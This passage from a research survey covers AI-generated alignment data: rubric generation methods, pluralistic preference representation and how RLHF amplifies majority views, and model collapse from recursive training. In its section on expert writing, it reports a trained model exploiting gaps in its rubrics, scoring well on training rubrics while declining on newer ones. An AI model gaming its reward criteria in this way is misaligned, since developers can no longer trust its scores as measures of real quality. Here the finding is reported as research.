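Recursive decomposition uses no human criteria or preference labels, and instead assumes that a stronger model gives better answers. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail on questions of value, where people may prefer caution or brevity, and recommend turning the filter off for those questions. *Rubricon* (2026) relies on a similar comparison between strong and weak models, and on a written guide to what makes a good criterion.

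The gains may not carry over to harder pairs. Sun and colleagues rebuilt recursive decomposition from its published description and tested it on the RubricBench pairs. The judge scored 57.6% with this method and 59.0% with ordinary rubrics it wrote itself. The original code was not available, so the rebuilt version may have left something out.

### Criteria from human examples

Other methods draw more on human material. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), a Qwen model wrote rubrics for medical questions after reading physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. The share of the physicians' criteria that it missed fell from 56% to 41%, and the share of its own criteria that it invented fell from 56% to 42%. The correlation between scores from its rubrics and scores from the physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55.

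One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric penalised advice to try manoeuvres that a woman giving birth can't perform on herself. The model's rubrics left this out with or without the examples, though the examples led it to include practical preparations for transport. The method also produced more overlapping criteria, which can count the same point twice, and it depends on people more directly than the other methods because experts must already have written rubrics for similar questions.

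Support Vector Rubrics needs only people's choices between answers. Sun and colleagues started with about 36,600 pairs of answers from a public collection. For each pair, a model proposed criteria that the preferred answer met better than the rejected one. This produced a bank of 1,024 criteria. A small network learned which criteria suit which requests and how much weight to give each. Further rounds concentrated on pairs the system still got wrong. For a new request, the system selects six criteria before the judge sees any answers.

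On the RubricBench pairs, this method scored 82.8%, while the experts' rubrics scored 83.1% with the same judge. Most of the gain came from the weights. With equal weights, the six selected criteria scored only 64.3%, while the top-ranked criterion alone scored 81.5%.

This nearly closes the gap on the benchmark, but RubricBench drew some of its pairs from the same public collection. Although the researchers removed overlapping text, the system may still have learned the habits of that collection's annotators. The system was also no better than the same judge with no rubric on the three general sets of comparisons (87.2% and 87.0%).

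The learned and human rubrics favored different answers in 26.8% of pairs, and each was right in about half of those. The learned bank had no criterion for asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request, which was what mattered in the savings question, and none for whether an answer had done the task. When a user wanted a personal statement polished, it ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the polished statement.

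### Criteria from expert writing

People's finished work can also show which criteria matter. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) removed a section from published research papers and had leading models write a replacement. Under rubrics that a model had written in the ordinary way, the replacement always scored higher than the original. These rubrics listed the paper's claims and results, so they rewarded sections that tried to summarise the whole paper and penalised deliberate omissions.

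The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that the rubrics would score the authors' sections above the model's replacements. On held-out papers, the model's sections led by an average of 4.2 points before the revisions, and the authors' sections led by 2.8 afterwards. The revised rubrics rewarded economy and keeping to the section's purpose. The process used only 52 sections from 13 papers.

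The rubrics seem to measure quality to some extent, although a method like this could learn only to detect human writing, good or bad. Human authors outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points on well-written papers and by 0.37 on badly written ones.

Li and colleagues used the rubrics to train a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. In a blind test on their own papers, they preferred its sections to the untrained model's 16 times to 2. In a similar experiment with fiction, for which prize-winning authors helped develop the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's stories 19 times to 1. Both tests were small, and the people who designed the method ran them.

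The model also learned to exploit gaps in the rubrics. After one round of training on the paper-writing task, it scored well on the rubrics it had trained on, but its score on a newer set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, where 10 is the human level. A second round that included the newer rubrics fixed this. On Wikipedia articles, the model improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, apparently because the judge used in training was too weak to apply the rubrics well.

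### Knowing which criterion should decide

Models seem able to come up with criteria. A model proposed all 1,024 criteria in the learned bank, and any leading model could explain why elderly walkers need to rest. But models can't reliably tell from a request which criterion should decide between two answers. Making that choice sets a large part of the standard, while checking answers against the criteria mostly applies it.

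The methods that came closest to human judgement learned these priorities from people's choices or finished work. This took much less human effort than RubricBench alone would suggest. Nobody had to write a rubric for each request, and 13 papers were enough to reverse a model's criteria for a good section.

But a system can learn only the priorities that its examples contain. The public collection used in Support Vector Rubrics had few pairs involving refusals, and only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concerned safety. On safety pairs, the system scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the experts' rubrics. A developer could fix this by collecting more examples of good refusals, if the people choosing them agree on what a good refusal is.

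## Can generated data represent people who disagree?

Generated data can represent people who disagree, but only if people have first said what they think. Without that information, a model tends to write answers that share one outlook, and the usual training methods narrow the range of views further.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 100/0

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a case in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. If a developer records only the majority's choice between a direct answer and a careful one, the label is the same as if every annotator had preferred the direct answer.

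Keeping all the votes doesn't solve the problem, because reinforcement learning exaggerates small preferences. In the RLHF formula, a 60% preference is a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, and it multiplies the odds of a direct answer by

$$e^{\,0.41/\tau} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

With τ at 0.1, the odds of the direct answer rise by a factor of about 58, so a model that first gave each kind of answer half the time ends up giving the direct one 98% of the time. Majority labels increase the direct answer's reward lead further. With a lead of 3 points, the odds rise by a factor of e<sup>30</sup> and the careful answer practically disappears. The model would preserve the 60/40 split only if τ were 1, a much stronger penalty than developers normally use.

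A model that follows the majority fully suits fewer people when they differ in several ways. If people split 60/40 on each of tone, length and formality, and these preferences are independent, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 22% of them.

Some of the disagreement that gets lost is only annotator carelessness, though. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive, and found that majority labels made models overconfident where people disagreed. But each post had only three annotators, so a two-to-one split could mean that one had misread it. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the least consistent annotators were also the most permissive about harm. When the researchers drew panels of five from only the more consistent annotators, the majority verdict changed on 17 prompts.

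In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether disagreement among raters is worth keeping. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender, and the raters disagreed roughly 85% of the time. The researchers then used the toxicity ratings to train seven models with DPO, handling the disagreement in five ways. GPT-4o mini scored the results.

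| Ratings used in training | Average fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One person's rating | 0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Keeping only the unanimous ratings did badly, probably because there were so few of them. The amount of data can't explain all the differences, since averaging leaves one label per answer, just as majority voting does, and it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment shows that disagreement contains useful information about toxicity. But one judge scored every model by the same standard, so the experiment doesn't show that the trained models represented the people who disagreed.

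### Answers that nobody generated

Keeping every annotator's vote is little use if the candidate replies are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If all the candidates are secular, a religious annotator can only pick the best of those, and the dataset records this as a preference. An AI judge told to choose on behalf of religious users would also have only secular replies to choose from.

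The researchers, most of them at Meta, first reported in July 2025 how common this is. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday requests such as help with a wedding toast. For each request, people chose between an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B and three answers that the researchers had selected to differ in values. Most of these sets varied along one of two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey:

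- *Traditional* values emphasise religion, family and authority, while *secular-rational* values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- *Survival* values emphasise economic and physical security, while *self-expression* values emphasise autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions.

In every country, people's choices covered the full range of both dimensions. The countries looked similar to each other, so most of the disagreement was between people in the same country.

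The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 leading models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner, compared with only 41% of people's scores. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers sampled from a model expressed traditional or survival values. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably help.

The 41% figure understates the models' popularity because it leaves out every case where someone chose the ordinary Llama answer. People chose that answer 35% of the time in India and 61% of the time in the United States. Many people evidently like what models already write, but the survey also shows that a large minority would choose something else if they could.

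Zhang and colleagues got more varied answers by asking a model to write four together that "represent diverse values", instead of sampling four separately. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%, although the prompt named neither type.

The researchers also tested whether the extra variety helps in training. They had GPT-4o pick the answer in each set that best expressed a given value, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on those choices, first with SFT and then with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that the trained model expressed the value better than the original model did, so 50% means no change.

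| Target value | Separate answers, one model | Separate answers, 21 models | Answers written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using the same judge for labelling and testing is reasonable here because the experiment compares sets of candidates and uses that judge for all of them. Llama could write traditional answers but rarely did so unprompted. Asking for "diverse values" still leaves the choice of which differences matter to the generator, and 40% of the sets produced this way had no traditional answer.

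Sampling from many models helped very little, probably because their outlooks are similar. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, found a similar pattern in the advice models give. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from Reddit, such as whether to move to a city for a more fulfilling life or stay in a small town for stability. When exploration and growth conflicted with benevolence and connection, all three models tended to favour growth. A developer who used all three to generate data would therefore mostly get the same advice from each.

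### Which training stage sets a model's opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) report in *Value Drifts* that a model gets most of its expressed opinions from SFT. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and repeatedly asked them 550 questions on 11 subjects, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive of the subject, opposed to it or neutral.

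Two popular SFT datasets shifted the smallest Llama's answers about immigration in different directions. Training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated from 175 human examples, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points. Each shift reflects the most common stance in the dataset. About 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral, many because GPT-3.5 had declined to give a view, and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

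The creators of these datasets wanted to teach models to follow instructions and weren't trying to pass on views about immigration. But the trained models picked up the tendencies of whichever model had written the answers. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with flattery, which was already present after SFT.

Preference training usually changed these opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues tested two standard preference datasets with three training methods: PPO, the classic RLHF algorithm; DPO; and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model with its starting point. Support for climate action rose by up to 27 points, but the changes were mostly small. This was because the preferred and rejected answers usually took almost the same position and differed in style or length, so the data contained little information about values.

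The researchers then widened the gap on purpose. They had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and trained models to prefer one side. These are the results on immigration for the small Llama after SFT on WildChat:

| Method | Rise in support when training favours support | Rise in opposition when training favours opposition |
|---|---|---|
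| DPO | 53 points | 46 points |
| SimPO | 15 points | 2 points |
| PPO | 0 points | 8 points |

Preference training can therefore change a model's opinions a lot if the paired answers really disagree. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point. That can't be the whole explanation, because after SFT on Alpaca, PPO raised the same model's opposition to immigration by 37 points, while DPO raised it by only 26. A method's effect evidently depends on the opinions the model starts with.

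### Turning a survey into training data

A developer can push a model towards either side without knowing how many people are on each side. The strongest case for generated data comes from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which took this information from the Integrated Values Survey of 156,658 people in 92 countries. Most of the survey's questions, such as how important family, work and leisure are, have fixed answers that are too terse for training a chat model.

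The researchers kept 41 groups of questions about how people ought to behave, and selected 100 representative respondents from each of 20 countries. For each person and group of questions, a language model received the person's background and answers. It wrote a realistic request, a reply that fitted the person's values and a plausible reply that did not. For example, the request for someone who values obedience over independence in children might come from a parent whose teenager ignores the house rules. A model then expanded the replies to the usual length for an assistant. This produced about 500,000 comparisons.

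The rewriting kept much of the survey's information. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% of the time using the generated replies, compared with 20% for guessing.

Agarwal and colleagues then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B for each of India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the copies on 900 dilemmas based on a different study of national cultures, which had surveyed middle managers. An AI judge scored the answers on nine dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and planning. The average gap between each copy's scores and its country's fell by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model where the user lived reduced the gap by at most 6.3%.

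Evaluators also compared pairs of answers, without knowing which model had written them, and judged which was more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model's answer over the original's 72% of the time in India and 71% in Japan. In Brazil they chose it 58% of the time, which could be due to chance. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the models' scores differed most, so the difference would be harder to see in ordinary use.

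Another experiment for India used the same two-step process to generate the same amount of data, but replaced the survey respondents with personas from an existing synthetic-data method. The gap fell by 7.0% with the personas and by 18.1% with the survey. The model had some information about India and could generate realistic situations and fluent replies without the survey, but most of the improvement depended on what Indians had told the interviewers.

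Training still lost most of the differences between countries. The five copies preserved only about 18% of the variation between the real national profiles, or 30% with SFT instead of DPO. Each copy was also trained to match a national average, which still combines the views of people who disagree. If most disagreement about everyday requests is within countries, as Zhang and colleagues found, a separate model for each country leaves most of it out.

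### Matching the whole range of answers

Another approach is to train a model on the percentages themselves. Jo (2026) did this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. One question was what priority the US government should give to spending more on education. About 54% of people called it a top priority, 34% important but not a top priority, 8% a lower priority, and 4% said it should not be done.

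Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log Q(v)$$

where *P*(*v*) is the share of people who gave answer *v* and *Q*(*v*) is the model's probability of giving it. For a 60/40 split, the loss is 0.67 if the model also gives 60/40, and 1.85 if it gives the majority's answer 99% of the time. Unlike majority labelling, this method penalises a model for being too certain.

Jo measured the distance between the model's answers and people's by how much probability would have to move, and how far along the answer scale, for the two to match. On questions left out of training, the average distance fell from about 0.22 to 0.13. Training on one subject usually helped with others, particularly related ones such as politics and trust in institutions. But the model did worse on a general knowledge test. A second model, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, started telling jokes without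 punchlines. The experiments used a model with only one billion parameters, which may be easier to damage than a large one.

Here, too, people supplied the opinions. The model extended them to questions outside its training data, which could be very useful for forecasting a poll.

Matching the population is less helpful when a model gives advice. If 60% of users want direct answers, the rest want less direct ones, and a model randomly gives direct answers 60% of the time, users will get the kind they want only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Always answering directly would succeed 60% of the time. A model can do better by adapting to each user, but it has to find out what that user wants, and it can't do that by guessing, as the poems about the sun showed. It can also set out several views in one answer, though this won't suit someone who wanted a short one.

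### Who should be represented

None of these methods determines whose views should count. A developer could try to represent a model's users, a country's adults or everyone in the world, and each choice would give a different split of opinion. Survey respondents told an interviewer what they valued, but they didn't agree to let an AI system promote those values to other people. In Coyne's terms, their answers are good evidence of opinion but don't have the authority of a decision.

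Representing people accurately can also conflict with other aims. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left the survey's values unchanged, so if a respondent thought bribery was justifiable or that men had more right to a job than women, the model wrote replies defending that view. Their trained models hardly moved towards the national profiles on some dimensions, including gender equality. The researchers suspect that Llama's earlier safety training limited the change. A developer may well welcome this effect, but it means that someone has already decided which values a country's model may express.

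Ali and colleagues found that the choice of raters affects a model's safety. Men rated the same answers as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced slightly more toxic answers. Models trained on ratings from liberal or white participants scored slightly higher for emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black participants, respectively. The second result is harder to interpret because GPT-4o mini did the scoring, and its scores may match some groups' views of emotional awareness better than others'.

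Training on toxicity ratings alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, while training on toxicity and emotional awareness together lowered it by only 0.159 and brought no clear extra gain in emotional awareness.

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives improves safety, and their comparison with majority voting supports this when everyone's ratings train one shared model. But if each group had its own model, the one trained only on men's ratings would be less safe, by their measure, than the one trained only on women's. A developer would then have to accept the difference or set a minimum safety standard that overrides some raters.

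## What is lost when models train repeatedly on generated data?

A model that trains repeatedly on its own output loses variety, starting with rare cases, and tends to become overconfident. Researchers call this loss of variety model collapse. Keeping the original data in the training set prevents most of the damage. Reinforcement learning narrows a model's range of views because it favours the majority's choice, but collapse can happen even when nothing favours one answer over another.

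### The simplest case

Suppose a model is only a bell curve fitted to people's heights. It has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The first model learns from *n* real heights and generates *n* artificial ones. A second model learns only from those, and so on. Each model estimates the variance as

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

where x̄ is the mean of its sample. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the heights in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the true mean μ. Their average squared distance from μ is exactly *s*² + (x̄ − μ)². The expected value of that sum is the true variance σ², and the expected value of (x̄ − μ)² is σ²/*n*, so

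$$E[s^2] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)$$

The next model loses the same fraction of whatever variance is left. After *m* rounds the expected variance is

$$E[s_m^2] = \sigma^2\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^m$$

With 100 heights per round, each round loses 1%. After 100 rounds about 37% of the variance remains.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* corrects the variance estimate, and the expected variance then stays constant. The variance still shrinks in most chains of models. If chance lowers it by 20% in one round and raises it by 20% in the next, 96% of the original variance is left. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) simulated 10,000 chains with 100 numbers per round and an estimate that was correct on average. About 10% of the chains had lost at least 95% of their variance after 100 rounds, and over 70% had after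 500 rounds. The variance grew enormously in a few chains, which kept the average up. A developer normally trains only one chain, so the typical result matters more than the average.

### Why rare cases go first

Imagine that one in every 1,000 of a model's replies about prednisone mentions people who take it because their adrenal glands have failed, and who must never stop. If a kind of reply has probability *q*, the chance that it is missing from *n* generated replies is

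$$(1 - q)^n$$

If a warning appears in one reply out of 1,000 on average, a sample of 1,000 replies has a 37% chance of missing it. For advice that appears in one reply out of 100, the chance is only 0.004%. If the warning is missing, a model that copied the frequencies in the sample exactly would never give it, and neither would later models trained on that model's replies. A real language model may still give the warning, because it also learns from related text.

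Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, proved a similar result for a simple model that chooses the next word. The chance that two words drawn from the model differ shrinks, on average, by the same factor of 1 − 1/*n* each round. Eventually only one word is left, and each word's chance of being the one left equals its original probability. If a model starts with 60% direct answers and 40% careful ones, it will end up giving only direct answers in 60% of chains and only careful ones in 40%. With *n* = 100 samples per round, reaching that point takes at least 96 rounds on average.

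### The 2024 experiment on language models

The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The paper proves that when a bell curve is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, its variance eventually falls to zero, even if each estimate is correct on average. It also tests OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles.

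The model predicted the 64 tokens that followed each 64-token passage in the articles, and the next generation trained on those predictions. The researchers measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on model predictions, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. The ninth generation of these models responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, the models got only slightly worse, though they also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

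Later generations of models produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as the theory predicts. They also produced some text that the first model would never have produced, because each generation added its own errors. Repetition was common, but Shumailov and colleagues found that penalising it made the models worse.

The models generated text with beam search, which favors highly probable continuations and leaves out rare ones, and this may have sped up the loss. But each generation of models also received prompts from the original articles, which probably slowed it. The experiment shows that collapse can happen in a language model, but it is a poor guide to how fast it would happen elsewhere.

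### Keeping the original data

In the chains described so far, new data mostly replaced old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with adding each generation's output to everything that came before. They trained small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Replacing the stories made each generation predict the original stories less well. Adding to them kept performance the same or improved it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests the value of keeping a fixed starting set, whoever wrote it.)

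They also proved why this works for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of *d* inputs. Each round adds *n* examples whose answers come from the previous model plus random noise of variance σ². If new examples replace the old ones, the expected error after *m* rounds is

$$\text{error}_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1}\times m$$

If the examples accumulate, it is

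$$\text{error}_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n - d - 1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the model 1/*i* as far. The squares of these distances, 1/*i*², never add up to more than about 1.64, however many batches there are.

With 10 inputs, 111 examples per batch and noise with a variance of 1, the first model's error is 0.1. The last row of the table is for comparison.

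| Data used in round 100 | Expected error |
|---|---|
| One batch from the previous model | 10 |
| 100 batches, all from the previous model | 0.52 |
| The original batch and all 99 generated ones | 0.16 |
| 100 batches of real data | 0.001 |

In the second row, more generated data helps but can't replace the original batch, because the error still grows slowly with each round. In the third row, the error stays close to its starting value even though real data makes up only 1% of the total.

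The proof assumes that the true relationship is linear, the noise is independent, every batch is the same size and uses the same inputs, and the fitting method is unbiased. Language models don't meet these conditions. The result also held less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models to generate faces, accumulating data slowed the deterioration but did not stop it, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

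### Does mixing only delay collapse?

If the original data eventually drops out, mixing data from several generations only delays collapse. Seddik and colleagues simulated chains of models in which each trained on the output of several recent ones, and these chains still collapsed to a single word, but later. When each model instead trained on the real data and the output of all earlier generations, the deterioration soon levelled off, and only one of 100 chains collapsed to a single word within 500 generations.

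Another objection is that even a small share of generated data does harm. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports findings that a small proportion can cause collapse and that larger models make it worse. Seddik and colleagues recommend using far less generated data than real data, but they base this on an upper limit on how far a model could drift, so exceeding that amount doesn't necessarily cause harm. In the same analysis, variety hardly fell even with much more generated data than real data, provided the real dataset was large.

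Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "collapse". Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for error that grows without limit, and accumulating data prevents collapse in that sense. But in the regression example, adding 99 batches of generated data still leaves the error 63% higher than the first model's. The same amount of real data would have cut the error to about a hundredth of its starting value. Someone who expected the extra data to improve the model would reasonably call the result with generated data a failure.

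Some researchers also think variance shrinks too slowly to matter in practice. Shi, Wu and colleagues agree in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), but they found that image generators degrade faster in another way. Within several rounds of training on generated pictures, the models stopped producing new images and began to copy their training data. The generated pictures formed tight clusters, although their overall range hardly changed.

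A chain of models can avoid collapse without any real data if the batches of generated data grow fast enough. Xu and colleagues show that when estimates are unbiased, batch size has to grow slightly faster than the number of rounds. In their example with a biased estimate, it has to grow faster than the square of that number, because biased errors don't average out.

### Selecting data with a checker

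Accumulating generated data does not by itself add information about the world, but checking the data can. If a program tests generated code and keeps only the code that passes, the next model learns from the test results as well as from its predecessor. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues showed that selecting generated data in this way can prevent collapse, and analysed when it does.

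The result depends on the checker's mistakes. Suppose 70% of a model's answers are correct, and the checker passes 95% of them. Another 25% contain errors that the checker usually detects, and it passes 10% of these. The remaining 5% contain an error that it never detects, so it passes them all. Each new model reproduces the mixture of answers that passed.

| Round | Correct | Noticeable errors | Hidden error |
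|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| 2 | 92% | under 1% | 7% |
| 10 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 50 | 52% | 0% | 48% |

The model improves quickly and then slowly gets worse. The checker wrongly rejects a few correct answers in every round but never rejects the hidden error, so that error gradually takes over. Measured by the checker, the model improves throughout. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Yi and colleagues that gains from an imperfect checker level off or reverse. Preventing collapse therefore doesn't show that the checker is right, and, as with a panel of judges, showing that takes outside evidence.

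When the checker judges by taste, repeated selection acts like reinforcement learning. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), by Ferbach and colleagues, proved that training on outputs people select pushes a model towards what they prefer. Suppose users keep 60% of direct answers and 40% of careful ones. If each model trains only on the answers they kept, the odds of a direct answer rise by a factor of 1.5 per round. Ten rounds have the same effect as the RLHF formula with τ at 0.1. Careful answers disappear much faster than they would through random loss, and the shift is always towards what the majority prefers.

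People's preferences may also change as they get used to a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) extends the analysis to this case and finds that preferences can drift along with the model. Real data can stabilize the process, but the developer's choice of real data affects both what the model eventually produces and what its users come to prefer.

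### Reused random seeds

A software setting may cause some rapid collapses. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a number called a seed determines the random draws. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) studies what happens when a developer gives every request in a batch the same seed and reuses it in every generation.

In vLLM, a popular program for running language models, each possible token gets a random number, and the token with the highest ratio of probability to random number wins. A token with probability *p* and random number *x* wins in a share of requests given by

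$$w = e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

Suppose the word "royal" has a 5% probability at the tenth position in every reply and gets a random number of 0.05, where the average is 1. If all the requests share that number, "royal" appears there in about 39% of replies instead of 5%. Training on those replies makes the word more likely. If its probability rises to 20% and the same random number comes up again, it appears there in 82% of replies.

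Liu and Han had models continue 4,200 openings from Wikipedia, trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 of the results, and repeated this three times. The table shows the share of four-word phrases that were unique, before the first round of training and after the third.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for all requests, reused every generation | 0.98 → 0.15 | 0.98 → 0.05 |
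| One for all requests, new every generation | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| One per request, reused every generation | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| One per request, new every generation | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

Models collapsed rapidly only when all requests shared a seed and each generation reused it. Seven models from five families collapsed under those conditions, and all seven kept their variety when each request had its own seed. Using a new shared seed in each generation still carried some risk, since single phrases spread to 15% and 30% of the samples in longer runs. Changing the seed after collapse did not undo the damage. One phrase had filled every sample from the collapsed StableLM-2 model, and it still appeared in 46% of samples when each request had its own seed.

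Without the reused seed, five of the eight models tested drifted slowly. By the third generation, their text was about 1.3 to 2 times as hard for another model to predict as it had been at the start. The other three models became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B ended up writing strings of brackets and punctuation. Measuring only variety would not have revealed this, because every string was different and the score for unique phrases stayed near 1.

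The problem also appears in published data. In a 2025 study of collapse that used Gemma 2 27B, three quarters of the texts released for one round occurred 54 to 60 times each, about what a shared seed would produce. Liu and Han don't claim this overturns the study's conclusions. Reused seeds also can't explain the 2024 *Nature* result, which used beam search, a method that normally makes no random draws. Most of Liu and Han's own experiments were single runs on small models, and the effect disappeared in the two models they tested with less random sampling.

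### Confidence after self-training

A model can also keep its accuracy while its confidence becomes less reliable. Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions fell only from 57.3% to 56.7%.

The model was badly overconfident from the start, with an average confidence of 96%. The researchers first corrected its confidence with a temperature, a number that divides the model's internal scores before they become probabilities. A high temperature makes every answer less certain. Five rounds later, with the same temperature, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 5 percentage points.

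Accuracy also fell from 87% to 80% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident. Changing the temperature generally can't repair this, because the problem is which answers get high confidence, not the overall level of confidence.

Training on one's own output doesn't have to increase confidence. If a model learns from exact samples of its own distribution, the average push on its parameters θ is zero:

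$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The model's common answers push it in one direction, and its rarer answers push it back just enough to cancel this on average. The model can still shift by chance, as the bell curve did with the corrected estimate.

The standard procedure upset this balance by training on each answer twice, which pulled the model towards that answer, and by leaving out the least likely tokens when sampling. Under this procedure, the average uncertainty in the model's generated answers fell by about 20% per round. Training on each answer once reduced the drop to about 6%. When the researchers also sampled from the full range of tokens, uncertainty stayed level, though they ran that version only once.

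Mixing in real data, the usual defence against collapse, left the model underconfident rather than overconfident. When reference answers replaced half of the model's own, its confidence ended up 19 points below its accuracy. Training on only the half of its answers it was most confident about made it more overconfident than training on a random half, although this was also a single run.

Sumit and colleagues corrected most of the change in overall confidence without new labels. After each round, they chose the temperature that made the model as uncertain, on average, as the corrected starting model had been on the same questions. This worked almost as well as choosing a new temperature with labels. For the model trained half on reference answers, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.19 to 0.07. For standard self-training, it stayed at 0.09 because overall confidence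 had changed little. The method still needs labels once, to correct the starting model, and it relies on later questions being about as hard as the earlier ones.

### What carries over to alignment data

None of these experiments used alignment data, which tends to be produced differently. Developers usually start from a model trained on a huge amount of human text, generate data once or a few times, and check it. They rarely train a long chain of models, each only on the previous model's answers. A developer who works from a constitution can also return to the same human-written document in each generation, though the model that interprets it may have changed.

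A few rounds of training on generated data do little harm when there are plenty of examples. By Seddik's formula, a model with 20 examples of a situation would keep 86% of its variety after three rounds, while one with only two would keep 13%. These figures are pessimistic because the formula assumes the model has no other information about the situation. Alignment datasets are often small, so unusual situations may well have only a few examples.

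Losing variety can also be the purpose of the training. If a model tells one user in 100 to stop prednisone overnight, the developer wants to remove that answer. But collapse removes rare answers whether they are harmful or useful, including a rare warning about adrenal failure, so the developer needs a checker that can distinguish between them.

Almost every method of making alignment data uses a judge or a filter, so the results on selection apply to alignment more directly than the results on recycling unfiltered data. An error that the judge never detects can spread even when the data stays varied. The findings on confidence probably apply too, since developers often train on the same answers several times.

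Using the same seed for every request can cause some repetition even in a dataset that a developer generates only once. When five of Liu and Han's models wrote samples with a shared seed, before any training, 6% to 9% of the samples opened with the same three words as another sample, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. Developers can easily fix this by giving each request its own seed.

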